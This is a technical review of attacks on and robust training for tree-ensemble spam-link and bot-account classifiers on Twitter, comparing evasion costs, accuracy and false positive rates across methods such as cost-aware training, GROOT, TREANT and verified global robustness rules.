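But the method can also overstate how hard evasion is, because it penalizes each feature change separately. Removing a distant server from a redirect chain is one edit, but it lowers several features, and the solver adds up all their penalties. With three of the four sets of penalties, the solver rejects the edit because lowering the distance carries an infinite penalty.

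An average also hides how much the links differ. If 90% of links cost 0.001 to disguise and the other 10% cost 0.091, the average is 0.010, but a spammer could get nine links out of ten through at 0.001 each. A curve showing the share of links that the classifier still judges correctly at each cost is more informative. Chen and colleagues plotted such curves for four other datasets, using the largest change to any feature instead of a weighted cost.

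### Attacking account detectors with scores alone

Kireev and colleagues estimated prices in dollars rather than scaled units. Their attack needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on any kind of classifier. They tested it on logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network called TabNet.

The attack treats every possible row as a point in a graph and connects two rows if they differ in a single feature. Starting from the real account, it looks at all the neighbouring rows and moves to the one with the highest value of

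(score after the change − score before) / cost of the change

where a higher score means that the classifier is closer to the verdict the attacker wants. If one change raises the score by 0.10 for $2 and another raises it by 0.06 for $0.50, the attack makes the second, because it gains 0.12 per dollar instead of 0.05. It repeats this step until the verdict flips or no affordable change is left.

A greedy search like this can miss a cheaper combination. Kireev and colleagues compared it with a slower search that always finds the lowest cost among the values it considers. The typical greedy solution cost the same as the best one. On average, though, greedy solutions cost 1.8 times as much, and a few cost over 100 times as much. The greedy results therefore slightly understate how vulnerable the classifiers are.

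On the Twitter data, which describe human and automated accounts, the results depended heavily on the spending limit:

| Most the attacker may spend | Share of verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% |
| $10,000 | 85% |
| No limit | 87% |
| $1 for each of the account's followers | 22% |

The last row shows the attack whose gain must cover its cost. The gain is the number of followers and the costs are in dollars, so each follower is treated as worth a dollar. Bought followers cost at most about five cents each in 2013. At that value, the attacker's budget would be one-twentieth as large, and the share would be the same or lower. Real followers who might click on a link could be worth more.

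These percentages cover only accounts that the classifiers had judged correctly before the attack. The published formula could also be read as a share of all accounts, but that share could not have reached 87% because the classifiers averaged 77.5% accuracy. The attack changed a correct verdict for roughly 62% of all accounts with a $1,000 limit and roughly 17% when it had to pay for itself.

Even with an 80% success rate, $1,000 is a lot to spend on disguising one account. For the same money, a spammer could buy hundreds of accounts that are more than five years old, at the 2024 price of $1.50 each. The results don't show how many accounts the attack could disguise for a few dollars, which matters more for bulk spam.

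The price list is also rough. Its four entries are 2.5 cents each for likes per post and retweets per post, and $2 each for the number of posts and the number of replies. Account age isn't on the list, although the paper names it as something the attacker can buy. If the $2 is the price of a single post, it is far too high for a spammer who posts with software.

Kireev and colleagues then tried the simple defence of zeroing every feature the attacker could change, in both training and testing. Average accuracy fell only from 0.775 to 0.773, while guessing would have scored 0.566. These features had contributed almost nothing to detection, yet they had let the attacker change up to 87% of the correct verdicts.

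Hiding the cheap features is therefore a useful first test for any detector, because a more complicated defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than the stripped-down model. It often will be, since hiding the features lowered accuracy from 0.755 to 0.685 on payment fraud data and from 0.680 to 0.556, not far above guessing, on home loan data. The stripped-down model also protects only against the changes that the researchers assumed, so a spammer who finds a way to change one of the remaining features can still evade it.

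These Twitter results are all about detecting automated accounts, not spam links. The data contain no redirect chains or landing servers, so neither the 80% nor the tiny loss of accuracy carries over to a link classifier.

### Newer attacks and benchmarks

If the exact solver finishes on a tree ensemble, no newer attack can find a smaller change under the same rules. Later research has mainly produced attacks that work on other models, need less knowledge, or preserve the relations between features.

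Simonetto and colleagues tested their phishing classifiers with the method from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). It combines a gradient attack with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines rows and keeps the most promising ones. The phishing data have 63 features and 14 rules about how they relate. For example, a site's hostname can't be longer than the full address. A row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack in the benchmark.

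Among the networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored these rules and robustness to attacks that obeyed them. An operator who compared classifiers using attacks that ignored the rules could therefore choose the wrong one. The Twitter results also call for caution, because the solver constraints that Chen and colleagues describe come only from the structure of the trees. But Simonetto and colleagues tested neural networks, and tree ensembles may behave differently.

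Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked boosted trees and two newer models that learn from labelled examples supplied at prediction time. They trained a small neural network to imitate each classifier's scores, ran a gradient attack on the imitation, and then tried the altered rows on the real classifier. The imitation provides the gradient that the trees lack, and the attacker needs only the real classifier's scores. The data came from network intrusion detection.

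They also added random noise of the same maximum size to the rows as a control. If noise flips as many classifications as the attack does, the classifier is unstable and the attack exploits no special weakness. In most of their tests, the attack flipped more classifications than noise did. Nassiri and colleagues note that the altered rows may not correspond to real traffic.

*Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents an attack that needs only the classifier's verdicts and also works on tree-based models. An attacker with only verdicts is closest to the position of a spammer on Twitter. Repeated test posts attract attention, so the number of attempts such an attack needs matters as much as its success rate.

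Recent benchmarks also differ in how they define a successful attack. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five attacks against four models on eleven datasets. It measures the success rate and how inconspicuous the changes are, for example how few features the attack alters and how close the new row stays to the original. It does not measure how much money or effort the attacker would need to make those changes.

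Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, go further by giving less weight to successful attacks that move a row too far. Their tool sets a distance threshold for each dataset. A successful attack within the threshold counts in full, while one at twice the threshold counts for a tenth. This filters out many implausible rows, but it can also hide real weaknesses in a spam detector. For example, a spammer who switches from an account with 50,000 posts to a new one changes the row enormously but pays only about the price of a new account.

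## Training decision trees against a spammer with a limited budget

The ordinary Twitter model is easy to evade partly because its training program kept whichever split best separated the training links at their existing values. The program counted a spam link just above a threshold as correctly separated, even though a tiny change would move the link below it. Chen and colleagues' program instead calculates how badly each split would do if an attacker with a limited budget altered the training links, and keeps the split with the best worst-case result. It therefore doesn't need a solver to generate disguised links one at a time.

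### From cost ratings to limits

The program first needs limits on how far an attacker can move each feature. Chen and colleagues used their cost ratings to set a box constraint, which lets feature j fall by at most lⱼ and rise by at most hⱼ. Each limit depends only on the rating, and lower-cost changes get wider limits. In one of their settings, M2, a negligible-cost change can cover 0.12 of the feature's range, a low-cost change 0.06 and a medium-cost change 0.03, while high-cost changes are impossible. The number of hashtags can therefore fall by 0.12 of its range but rise by only 0.06, and the geographic distance of a redirect chain can't fall at all.

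Each of these limits costs 0.12 to reach at unit prices of 1, 2 and 4, so they match a spammer who spends a fixed budget on one feature. That assumption is right for a single split, which tests only one feature. Across a whole tree, the box overstates what the spammer can do, because it allows them to spend 0.12 on every feature at once.

### Judging a threshold by its worst case

For a threshold η on feature j, an attacker can move a link across if

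η − hⱼ ≤ xⱼ < η + lⱼ

The limits swap sides because links below the threshold have to rise to cross it and links above it have to fall. Call the links that always stay below the threshold L and those that always stay above it R. The attacker can put each of the remaining links on either side. The split's worst-case gain is

G(I) − max G(L ∪ ΔL, R ∪ ΔR)

where I is the set of all links that reach this point in the tree, G is the impurity (averaged over the two sides by size after the split), and the maximum covers every way of dividing the uncertain links into ΔL and ΔR. Boosted trees use a loss function in place of Gini impurity, but the procedure is the same.

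With n uncertain links there are 2ⁿ divisions, which is over a million for 20 links, and the program would have to search them again for every threshold. Chen and colleagues use a greedy shortcut that places each uncertain link once:

```
for each feature j and threshold η:
    L = links that stay below η under any permitted change
    R = links that stay at or above η under any permitted change
    for each remaining link p:
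        if G(L + p, R) > G(L, R + p): add p to L
        else: add p to R
    worst gain = G(all links) − G(L, R)
keep the feature and threshold with the highest worst gain
```

Take eight invented links and one feature that tends to be higher for spam. The harmless links lie at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50, and the spam links at 0.56, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90. The attacker can lower a value by 0.20 or raise it by 0.05. The program tries the seven midpoints between neighbouring links:

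| Threshold | Gain without attack | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.175 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.53 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.625 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.775 | 0.07 | 0 |

Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.53, which separates the two classes perfectly. But the spam links at 0.56, 0.60 and 0.65 can all fall below 0.53, and the harmless link at 0.50 can rise above it. The greedy procedure starts with three harmless links on the left and the spam link at 0.90 on the right. It puts the remaining harmless link on the right, where it worsens the split most, and then the three remaining spam links on the left. Both sides are now half spam, so the split's gain is 0.

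With the split at 0.35, no spam link can cross, because the nearest one can fall only to 0.36. The harmless link at 0.50 could fall to 0.30, but this would improve the split, so in the worst case it stays where it is. The left side has three harmless links, and the right side has one harmless link and four spam links. The right side's impurity is 0.32, so the weighted average is 0.20 and the gain is 0.30, with or without an attack. In exchange for this protection, the split wrongly flags the harmless link at 0.50 as spam.

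A uniform limit would have made this threshold look less useful than it is. To cover the spammer's easiest change, the limit would have to allow changes of 0.20 in both directions. The harmless links at 0.15 and 0.20 could then rise to 0.35 or above, and the threshold's worst-case gain would drop to 0.07. In a real tree with many features, the program might then choose a worse feature.

### Nineteen boxes for Twitter links

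Chen and colleagues trained boosted models on the 25 Twitter features with 19 boxes, M1 to M19. The boxes belong to four families, and those within a family differ only in scale. For example, each of M2's limits is 1.5 times the corresponding limit in M1.

For comparison, they trained three models, C1 to C3, with the method from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which gives every feature the same limit in both directions. The table shows seven of the 23 models. The evasion costs use two of the four sets of prices from the solver tests: 1, 2 and 4 with high-cost changes forbidden, and 1, 2 and 3 with high-cost changes also priced at 3.

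| Model | Limits (negligible / low / medium / high) | Accuracy | False positive rate | Evasion cost, high-cost changes forbidden | Evasion cost, high-cost changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| M1 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.02 / 0 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| M2 | 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| M6 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |
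| C1 | 0.03 for all | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| C2 | 0.05 for all | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| C3 | 0.10 for all | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |

### What the tenfold gain is worth

The paper's main result is that M2's evasion cost is 10.6 times that of the ordinary model, 0.106 compared with 0.010. The ordinary model's evasion cost was very low, though. If the longest redirect chain in the data had 50 addresses, removing two of them would have a cost of 0.08, and removing three would have a cost of 0.12. On average, evading M2 would then be about as hard as removing two or three addresses from the chain.

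M2 also wrongly flags 4.09% of harmless links, compared with 0.89% for the ordinary model. On a day with 14 million harmless links, that would mean about 570,000 false alarms instead of about 125,000. M1 wrongly flags 2.05% of harmless links and has 9.9 times the ordinary model's evasion cost. M2 produces twice as many false alarms as M1, but its evasion cost is only 7% higher.

However, M1's advantage depends on the costs assigned to feature changes. When the attacker can make high-cost changes, the average cost of evading M1 falls by almost half, from 0.099 to 0.051. This setting also lowers the cost of a medium-cost change from 4 to 3, but that could reduce the average by at most a quarter. Unless the two averages come from very different samples of links, the rest of the drop must come from changes to features that M1's training treated as fixed, such as the distance a chain covers. That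 assumption is risky because a spammer can shorten the distance by dropping a remote server from the chain. The cost of evading M6, whose training allowed for such changes, falls only from 0.104 to 0.090. M6 is more accurate than M2, has fewer false positives and costs almost as much to evade, so it is a better choice than the model behind the headline figure.

False positive rates depend on the cutoff, so a fairer comparison adjusts every model's cutoff until it flags the same share of harmless links:

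| Model | Spam caught at 1% false positives | Spam caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| M1 | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| M2 | 79.5% | 98.9% |
| M6 | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| C1 | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| C2 | 79.1% | 92.5% |
| C3 | 69.3% | 86.1% |

At 1% false positives, M2 misses about one spam link in five before anyone tries to evade it, while the ordinary model misses about one in 400. A higher cutoff also lowers the evasion cost, because the spammer doesn't have to reduce the score as much. Chen and colleagues report each model's evasion cost without varying the cutoff, so the tenfold gain may shrink for an operator who can't accept more than 1% false positives.

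### Is it the cost ratings that help?

C2 and C3 cost more to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models under all four sets of prices that Chen and colleagues tried. They aren't better detectors, though, because they flag 7% and 12% of harmless links. A classifier that flagged every link would be impossible to evade, but it would also be useless. Comparing evasion costs is therefore only informative for models with similar error rates.

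Chen and colleagues base their case for cost ratings largely on a comparison of M6 with C1. M6 is more accurate, has half the false positive rate and costs 13% to 30% more to evade, depending on the prices. They explain that a uniform limit makes accurate training harder because it lets the attacker change every feature by the same large amount.

That explanation doesn't fit this pair of models. C1's training allowed changes of 0.03 to every feature, while M6's allowed at least 0.03 and up to 0.09. M6 therefore faced a stronger attacker in training, which should have made it harder to train accurately. Its advantage more likely comes from the greedy algorithm, since C1 was trained with a different one. In tests on four other datasets, where both algorithms used uniform limits, evading the greedy algorithm's boosted models took changes 25% larger on average, which is about the size of M6's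 lead. Chen and colleagues also had 19 chances to find a good cost-aware model and only three to find a good uniform one.

The ratings may still help, as they do in the invented example. Training the greedy algorithm on the Twitter links with uniform limits would show how much they help, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The ordinary model was also much smaller than the robust ones, with 30 trees of up to 8 levels compared with 150 trees of up to 24, so training method isn't the only difference between them. Robust models may need the extra size, since Hongge Chen and colleagues had to use deeper trees on some datasets to match the accuracy of ordinary models. But the extra size probably doesn't explain the gain in robustness. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) tested ordinary random forests and found that on larger datasets,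 smaller changes tended to be enough to fool deeper trees, while the number of trees mattered little. If boosted trees behave the same way, an ordinary model as large as M2 would be even easier to evade than the small one. Including an ordinary model of that size in the comparison would have settled the question.

### Why a larger box can backfire

An operator might expect that preparing for a richer spammer makes a classifier harder to evade. In the first family of boxes, this was true only up to a point:

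| Model | Budget assumed in training | False positive rate | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.08 | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| M2 | 0.12 | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| M3 | 0.20 | 4.10% | 0.064 |
| M4 | 0.28 | 4.25% | 0.043 |
| M5 | 0.32 | 9.62% | 0.034 |

M5 was trained against a budget four times as large as M1's, but its evasion cost is only a third of M1's, and it flags nearly five times as many harmless links. In the second family, evasion cost fell each time the box was enlarged. In the third it went up and down, and in the fourth it rose from 0.028 to 0.051.

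The eight invented links suggest one reason. If the attacker can lower values by 0.40 and raise them by 0.10, twice as much as before, the worst-case gain is 0 at all seven thresholds. The program then has no basis for choosing 0.35, although this threshold still stops the weaker attacker completely. With many features, it would choose among the splits that still had some worst-case gain, and those might separate spam poorly. The uniform models don't show this pattern. Their evasion cost rose with each larger limit, but their false positives also rose quickly.

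An operator therefore can't pick a box by estimating the spammer's budget and adding a safety margin. Chen and colleagues recommend training with several boxes and comparing the results. The comparison should use links not used in training or the final test, because the best of many models usually performs better on the data used to select it than on new data.

### Four cases or a greedy search

The cost-aware method is one of several that account for the attacker when choosing splits. An older approach adds disguised examples to the training data, as Kantchelian and colleagues did for boosted trees. According to Hongge Chen and colleagues, this made the model more robust when the attacker could change only a few features, but less robust under other limits on the attacker. They suggest the early trees are a weak point because boosting doesn't change them when it adds new disguised examples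 in later rounds.

Their own method judges each split by the worst of four cases for the points an attacker could move across it: none move, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. This is fast, and it greatly improved robustness on images of handwritten digits. Fooling an ordinary boosted model took an average change of 0.072 in pixel brightness, compared with 0.373 for the robust model. Both models classified 98.0% of the unaltered digits correctly. But on a set of genetic data, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

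Checking only four cases can miss the worst one. Suppose two harmless links always stay left of a threshold and two spam links always stay right. One more harmless link and one more spam link lie just left of the threshold and can cross it. The gain is 0.25 if neither link crosses or if both do, so the four-case method gives that as the worst-case gain. But if only the harmless link crosses, each side has two links of one kind and one of the other, and the gain falls to 0.06. The greedy algorithm finds this case because it places each link separately.

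On the four other datasets, Chen and colleagues compared how much damage the two algorithms found at each split. The greedy one found more in 88% to 99.7% of splits, depending on the dataset, and less in at most 9%. Evading their random forests, trained with uniform limits, took changes 1.7 times as large as evading forests trained with the four-case method. The greedy forest's result is less impressive on one dataset, where 90.5% of the test examples belonged to one class. It was 92.3% accurate there mainly because it rarely predicted the other class, which also makes a model hard to fool but not very useful.

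### When the attacker waits for the whole tree

Both algorithms judge a split before the rest of the tree exists, while a real attacker sees the finished tree. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, illustrate this problem with seven data points. They measure the squared error after the attacker makes the most damaging changes allowed. An ordinary first split had an error of 5. A split chosen with the attacker in mind reduced it to 3.7, but this figure assumed that the attacker would push one particular point into the right branch. A second split then improved the predictions in the right branch. The attacker could now do more damage by sending that point left, so the error rose to 3.75.

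TREANT prevents this by carrying constraints down the tree. Each new split must leave the attacker's earlier choice at least as damaging as the alternative, so the program's assumption stays correct as the tree grows. In the example, the second split then reduced the error to 3. The cost-aware algorithm has no such constraints, so later splits can undermine its earlier ones.

TREANT also represents a budget more faithfully than a box does. The operator writes rules that state which values an attacker can change, by how much, and how much of the budget each change uses. The attacker can apply the rules in any order until the budget runs out. For example, a rule might let a spammer whose chain has more than three addresses remove one for 2 units of budget. A spammer with a budget of 6 could use this rule up to three times, or use it once and put the remaining 4 units towards changing another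 feature. On three public datasets, Calzavara and colleagues report that TREANT's area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a model ranks examples over all cutoffs, was about 10% to 20% higher under the strongest attack than that of earlier robust methods.

TREANT is slow to train because it works out the possible attacks in advance, and their number grows exponentially with the number of rules. In tests by Gerlach and colleagues, it took 48 minutes to train on 351 examples and did not finish within 48 hours on the larger datasets. The Twitter training set has almost 300,000 links.

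### Moving only the spam

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents a faster alternative called GROOT. Like the cost-aware method, it accepts separate limits for raising and lowering each feature. It also lets the operator specify that only malicious examples can change, since people who post harmless links don't try to make them look like spam. Chen and colleagues mention a similar rule as an option, but the box they describe for Twitter applies to every training link.

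If only spam moves, GROOT can calculate the worst case directly. A split gains nothing when both sides contain the same proportion of spam, so the attacker moves links until the proportions are as close as possible. The ideal number of uncertain spam links on the left is

x = (L₀(R₁ + U) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

where L₀ and R₀ are the harmless links on each side, L₁ and R₁ are the spam links that can't cross, and U is the number of spam links that can. At the threshold of 0.53 in the invented example, L₀ is 4, R₀ and L₁ are 0, R₁ is 1 and U is 3. The formula gives 4, but only three spam links can move, so all three go left and the gain falls from 0.50 to 0.07. The cost-aware method put it at 0 because it also moved the harmless link.

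GROOT also has a setting for the share of attackers expected to try evasion. A low value puts more weight on accuracy for undisguised examples. This could suit a platform where most spammers don't adapt, though the platform would have to estimate how many do.

Vos and Verwer compared single trees with up to four levels on 14 datasets, with the same limit on how far the attacker could change each feature. GROOT and TREANT were about equally accurate under attack, roughly 21% better than ordinary trees and 2% better than the four-case method. GROOT trained about a hundred times faster than TREANT. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, the ordinary tree classified 34.0% correctly under attack, compared with 83.7% for TREANT, 84.3% for the four-case method and 87.4% for GROOT.

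### Which method is strongest

GROOT also scores each split without considering the rest of the tree. In ordinary training, choosing splits by Gini impurity is equivalent to minimising squared error. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* that, under attack, minimising the worst-case impurity minimises only a lower bound on that error. A good training score can therefore underestimate the damage an attacker does. The proof covers Gini impurity, not the loss function in the boosted Twitter models, but those models also score each split in isolation.

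Guo and colleagues instead count a training example as lost if the attacker can move it to any leaf in the tree that gives the wrong answer. Their trees averaged 78.0% accuracy under attack on 18 datasets, compared with 72.3% for GROOT, 65.3% for the four-case method and 29.2% for ordinary trees. In the same tests, Vos and Verwer's method from *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), which searches for the best possible tree as a whole, averaged 73.4%, but the search had only 30 minutes per tree and stopped at four levels.

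All these results are for single trees. An ensemble may not be robust even if each of its trees is. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) therefore train boosted trees to reduce an upper limit on the whole ensemble's loss. They calculate this limit by letting the attacker choose a different disguise for each tree. A real attacker has to use one disguise for all the trees, so the true loss can't exceed the limit.

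Gerlach and colleagues tested most of these methods as ensembles on six datasets. They tuned the settings of every model, including the ordinary ones, for both accuracy and robustness. The results on payment fraud show the largest differences:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 seconds |
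| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Four-case method, random forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 seconds |
| Four-case method, boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 seconds |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting | 78% | 78% | 47 minutes |

Over all six datasets, GROOT forests and Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting were the most robust, and GROOT trained far faster. On three of them, though, ordinary forests with well-chosen settings were nearly as robust as the best specialised methods.

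Gerlach and colleagues couldn't explain the weak result for boosted trees with the four-case method. C1, C2 and C3 in the Twitter study are models of this type, so outperforming C1 may be weak evidence of how the cost-aware method would do against the best alternatives. Gerlach and colleagues cite the cost-aware method but didn't test it, and neither did Guo and colleagues. GROOT accepts separate limits for each feature and direction, so researchers could give it the same cost ratings and train it on the same Twitter links.

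## Limiting how far cheap features can change the verdict

Cost-aware training assumes that a spammer can change each feature only by a limited amount, but a real spammer can use any number of hashtags at almost no cost. The simplest remedy is to remove such features from the classifier, so editing them has no effect. When Kireev and colleagues did this with their bot detectors, accuracy hardly changed.

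Removing low-cost features hurts detection much more for spam links. Yizheng Chen, the first author of the cost-aware study, and colleagues tested this in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021). Without the four low-cost features (the numbers of mentions, hashtags and posts, and the share of an account's posts that contain a link), a boosted ensemble of ten trees caught 79.9% of the spam links in the test set. Another ten-tree ensemble, which kept these features but had a proved limit on their influence, caught 97.6% and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless links.

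The team gives no false positive rate for the first ensemble, so the two detection rates aren't strictly comparable. But the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, was also higher for the second ensemble (0.986 versus 0.961).

### Why a feature that is easy to fake can still help

A cheap feature is useful as long as some spammers don't bother to fake it. Suppose a classifier adds one score from the expensive features to another from the cheap ones and flags a link if the total is at least 0. The cheap features can add or subtract at most 1.5. Here are the totals for three invented spam links:

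| Link | Expensive features only | All features, no disguise | All features, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Without the cheap features, the classifier always catches A and B and always misses C. With them, it catches all three links if the spammers don't disguise their posts, but only A if they do. Keeping the cheap features therefore catches more careless spammers and fewer careful ones. The limit of 1.5 protects A, which a spammer could otherwise disguise too.

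The 79.9% and 97.6% figures were measured on undisguised spam. If every spammer started to edit the cheap features, the first ensemble would still catch 79.9%, because it doesn't use them. The second might miss any link that isn't like A, and the team doesn't report how many links were like A. Which ensemble is better therefore depends on how many spammers adapt. An operator could also run both and block a link if either flags it, but this would produce more false positives.

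### Five rules for every possible input

The solver attack from Kantchelian and colleagues measures how hard it is to disguise particular links. Its results may not hold for new links that differ from those tested. A global robustness property is a rule that the classifier satisfies for every possible input, including links nobody has posted yet.

The paper on global robustness defines five such rules. In the formulas below, F(x) is the classifier's score for the row x, and the classifier flags a link if F(x) ≥ 0. The function g turns a score s into a probability of spam:

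g(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, a score of 2 to 88% and a score of 3.9 to 98%.

Monotonicity means that raising a feature can never lower the score:

if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

For links, the team applied this rule to seven of the eight shared-resource features, such as the number of domains per landing server, so a spammer can never look more harmless by putting more scam domains on a server. In a second classifier, for spam accounts, the team applied the rule in the other direction, so that having more followers could only lower the score. To lower the score this way, a spammer would have to buy followers, which the team's study of account prices had found to be expensive.

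Stability limits how much one feature can matter:

if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

The invented two-tree ensemble in the solver example satisfies this rule for hashtags with c = 2. If a redirect chain has at least four addresses, the score is 2.5 with three or more hashtags and 0.5 with fewer. For shorter chains, the number of hashtags doesn't affect the score. Changing only the number of hashtags can therefore change a link's score by at most 2.

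High confidence protects only links that the classifier is almost sure about:

if x and x′ differ only in low-cost features and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0

With δ at 0.98, a spammer can't get a link through by editing hashtags if the classifier gives the link at least a 98% probability of being spam. Hashtags can still decide the verdict on links with lower probabilities. This exception is necessary because a classifier that uses hashtags at all will usually have some links so close to the cutoff that one hashtag changes the verdict.

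Redundancy divides the low-cost features into groups and requires a spammer to change something in every group:

if g(F(x)) ≥ δ, the high-cost features are equal and at least one group is unchanged, then F(x′) ≥ 0

The team used this rule only for accounts and required it to hold for any two of four groups of features. One group contains two measures of how often the account posts links, and another contains its total and daily numbers of posts. A spammer who changes only the two link measures therefore can't reverse a confident verdict.

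The small-neighbourhood rule covers slight changes to all features at once, including expensive ones:

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε × σᵢ for every feature i, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c × ε

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. If chain length had a standard deviation of two addresses and ε were 1.5, the rule would cover any change of up to three addresses, together with changes of up to 1.5 standard deviations in every other feature.

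### Adding trees and removing counterexamples

To check a rule, the team extended the kind of integer program that finds the cheapest disguise for one link. In that program, only the disguised link is unknown. A global rule covers every link, so both x and x′ are unknown, and each gets its own yes-or-no variables for the thresholds. If the rule holds a feature fixed, that feature's variables must be equal for x and x′. The solver then searches for a pair that breaks the rule, which would be a counterexample. If it proves that no such pair exists, the rule holds for every possible input.

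Training alternates between adding trees and repairing the ensemble:

```
for each new tree:
    add the tree to the ensemble
    while the ensemble breaks a rule:
        find a counterexample (x, x′)
        add a constraint that rules it out
        if no values satisfy all the constraints: stop and report failure
        retrain for one pass under the constraints
```

The repair works on a slightly more general model than a tree ensemble. The program turns each leaf into a clause, such as "if the link share is below 0.285 and the account has fewer than 1,429.5 followers, add −1.71". The score is the sum of the values of the clauses that apply. Retraining can change thresholds as well as values, so the clauses may no longer form a tree. The program temporarily replaces each sharp threshold with a steep curve to allow gradual adjustment.

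The paper works through one repair on a small classifier for spam accounts, with a stability limit of 1 on the share of posts that contain links. The solver finds a counterexample with 2,000 followers. If this account lowers its link share from 0.9 to 0.223, its score changes by 1.31. One clause, with the value R₃, applies before the change, and another, with the value R₁, applies afterwards. The program therefore adds the constraint

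|R₃ − R₁| ≤ 1

Suppose R₃ is 0.80 and R₁ is −0.51, which violates the constraint by 0.31. The closest pair of values that satisfies it is 0.645 and −0.355, because each value moves by half the excess. The training program makes such corrections while it adjusts the classifier to reduce errors on the training data. A single constraint corrects the classifier for every account to which the same clauses apply, not just the one the solver found. In the example, the classifier still breaks the limit elsewhere after one pass, so the loop has to continue.

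For high confidence, the program uses a stricter constraint than the rule. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so the program requires the score in each counterexample to drop by less than 3.9. A link that starts at 3.9 or above therefore stays at or above 0.

The loop always ends, but it can fail if the constraints contradict each other. The team still trained all 15 models it had planned, which covered websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency as well as links and accounts. Training a link model took a median of three days, compared with one minute for an ordinary ensemble, and the search for counterexamples was the slowest part. To shorten this search for the high-confidence rule, the team built the first six trees without cheap features, so those trees obeyed the rule automatically. Only the last four trees could use hashtags, mentions and the other two cheap features.

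### What each rule cost in accuracy

The team trained one link model for each of four rules. For accounts, it used 40,000 examples with 15 features, eight of them low-cost. It also trained an account model with all five rules.

| Model | Spam links caught | Harmless links flagged | Spam accounts caught | Harmless accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 99.0% | 1.5% | 87.0% | 2.3% |
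| Standard monotonic boosting | 99.4% | 1.7% | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Monotonicity, training loop | 96.3% | 3.5% | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 92.9% | 3.3% | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | not applied | not applied | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 97.1% | 2.8% | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five rules | none reported | none reported | 81.6% | 2.4% |

The account model with all five rules caught 5.4 percentage points less spam than the ordinary one and wrongly flagged 0.1 points more harmless accounts. Roughly half of the 4,000 test accounts were harmless, so it missed about 110 more spammers and wrongly flagged about two more harmless accounts.

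For links, the main drawback is false positives. On a day with 14 million harmless links, the ordinary ensemble would wrongly flag about 210,000 and the high-confidence model about 760,000. The cost-aware model M6, using a different random split of the same data, caught 99.5% of undisguised spam at a false positive rate of 5%. The high-confidence model caught less of this spam at a slightly higher false positive rate, but M6 had 150 trees and no guarantee.

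Some of the lost accuracy comes from the training method rather than the rules. The solver confirmed that the high-confidence model also satisfies the stability rule, with the same limit as the model trained for stability. Yet the high-confidence model caught 97.6% of the spam, while the stability model caught 92.9%. The high-confidence model had a higher false positive rate, but also a higher area under the ROC curve. A better training method might therefore satisfy the same rules while losing less accuracy.

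The ordinary link ensemble violated all four rules. For some input, changing one cheap feature moved its score by more than 8, enough to change its estimate from a 98% chance that the link is spam to a 98% chance that it is harmless. The team also trained neural networks on examples altered by attacks, which encourages them to follow the same rules but doesn't prove that they do so for every input. On the link data, later attacks made every one of these networks violate even the rule it had been trained to follow.

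### Monotonic classifiers

An operator who wants only monotonicity doesn't need the slow loop, because XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, can enforce monotonicity while building each tree. At a split on a monotonic feature, it never gives the branch for higher values a lower score than the branch for lower values. The model's score is the sum of the trees' scores, so if raising a feature can't lower any tree's score, it can't lower the model's score either.

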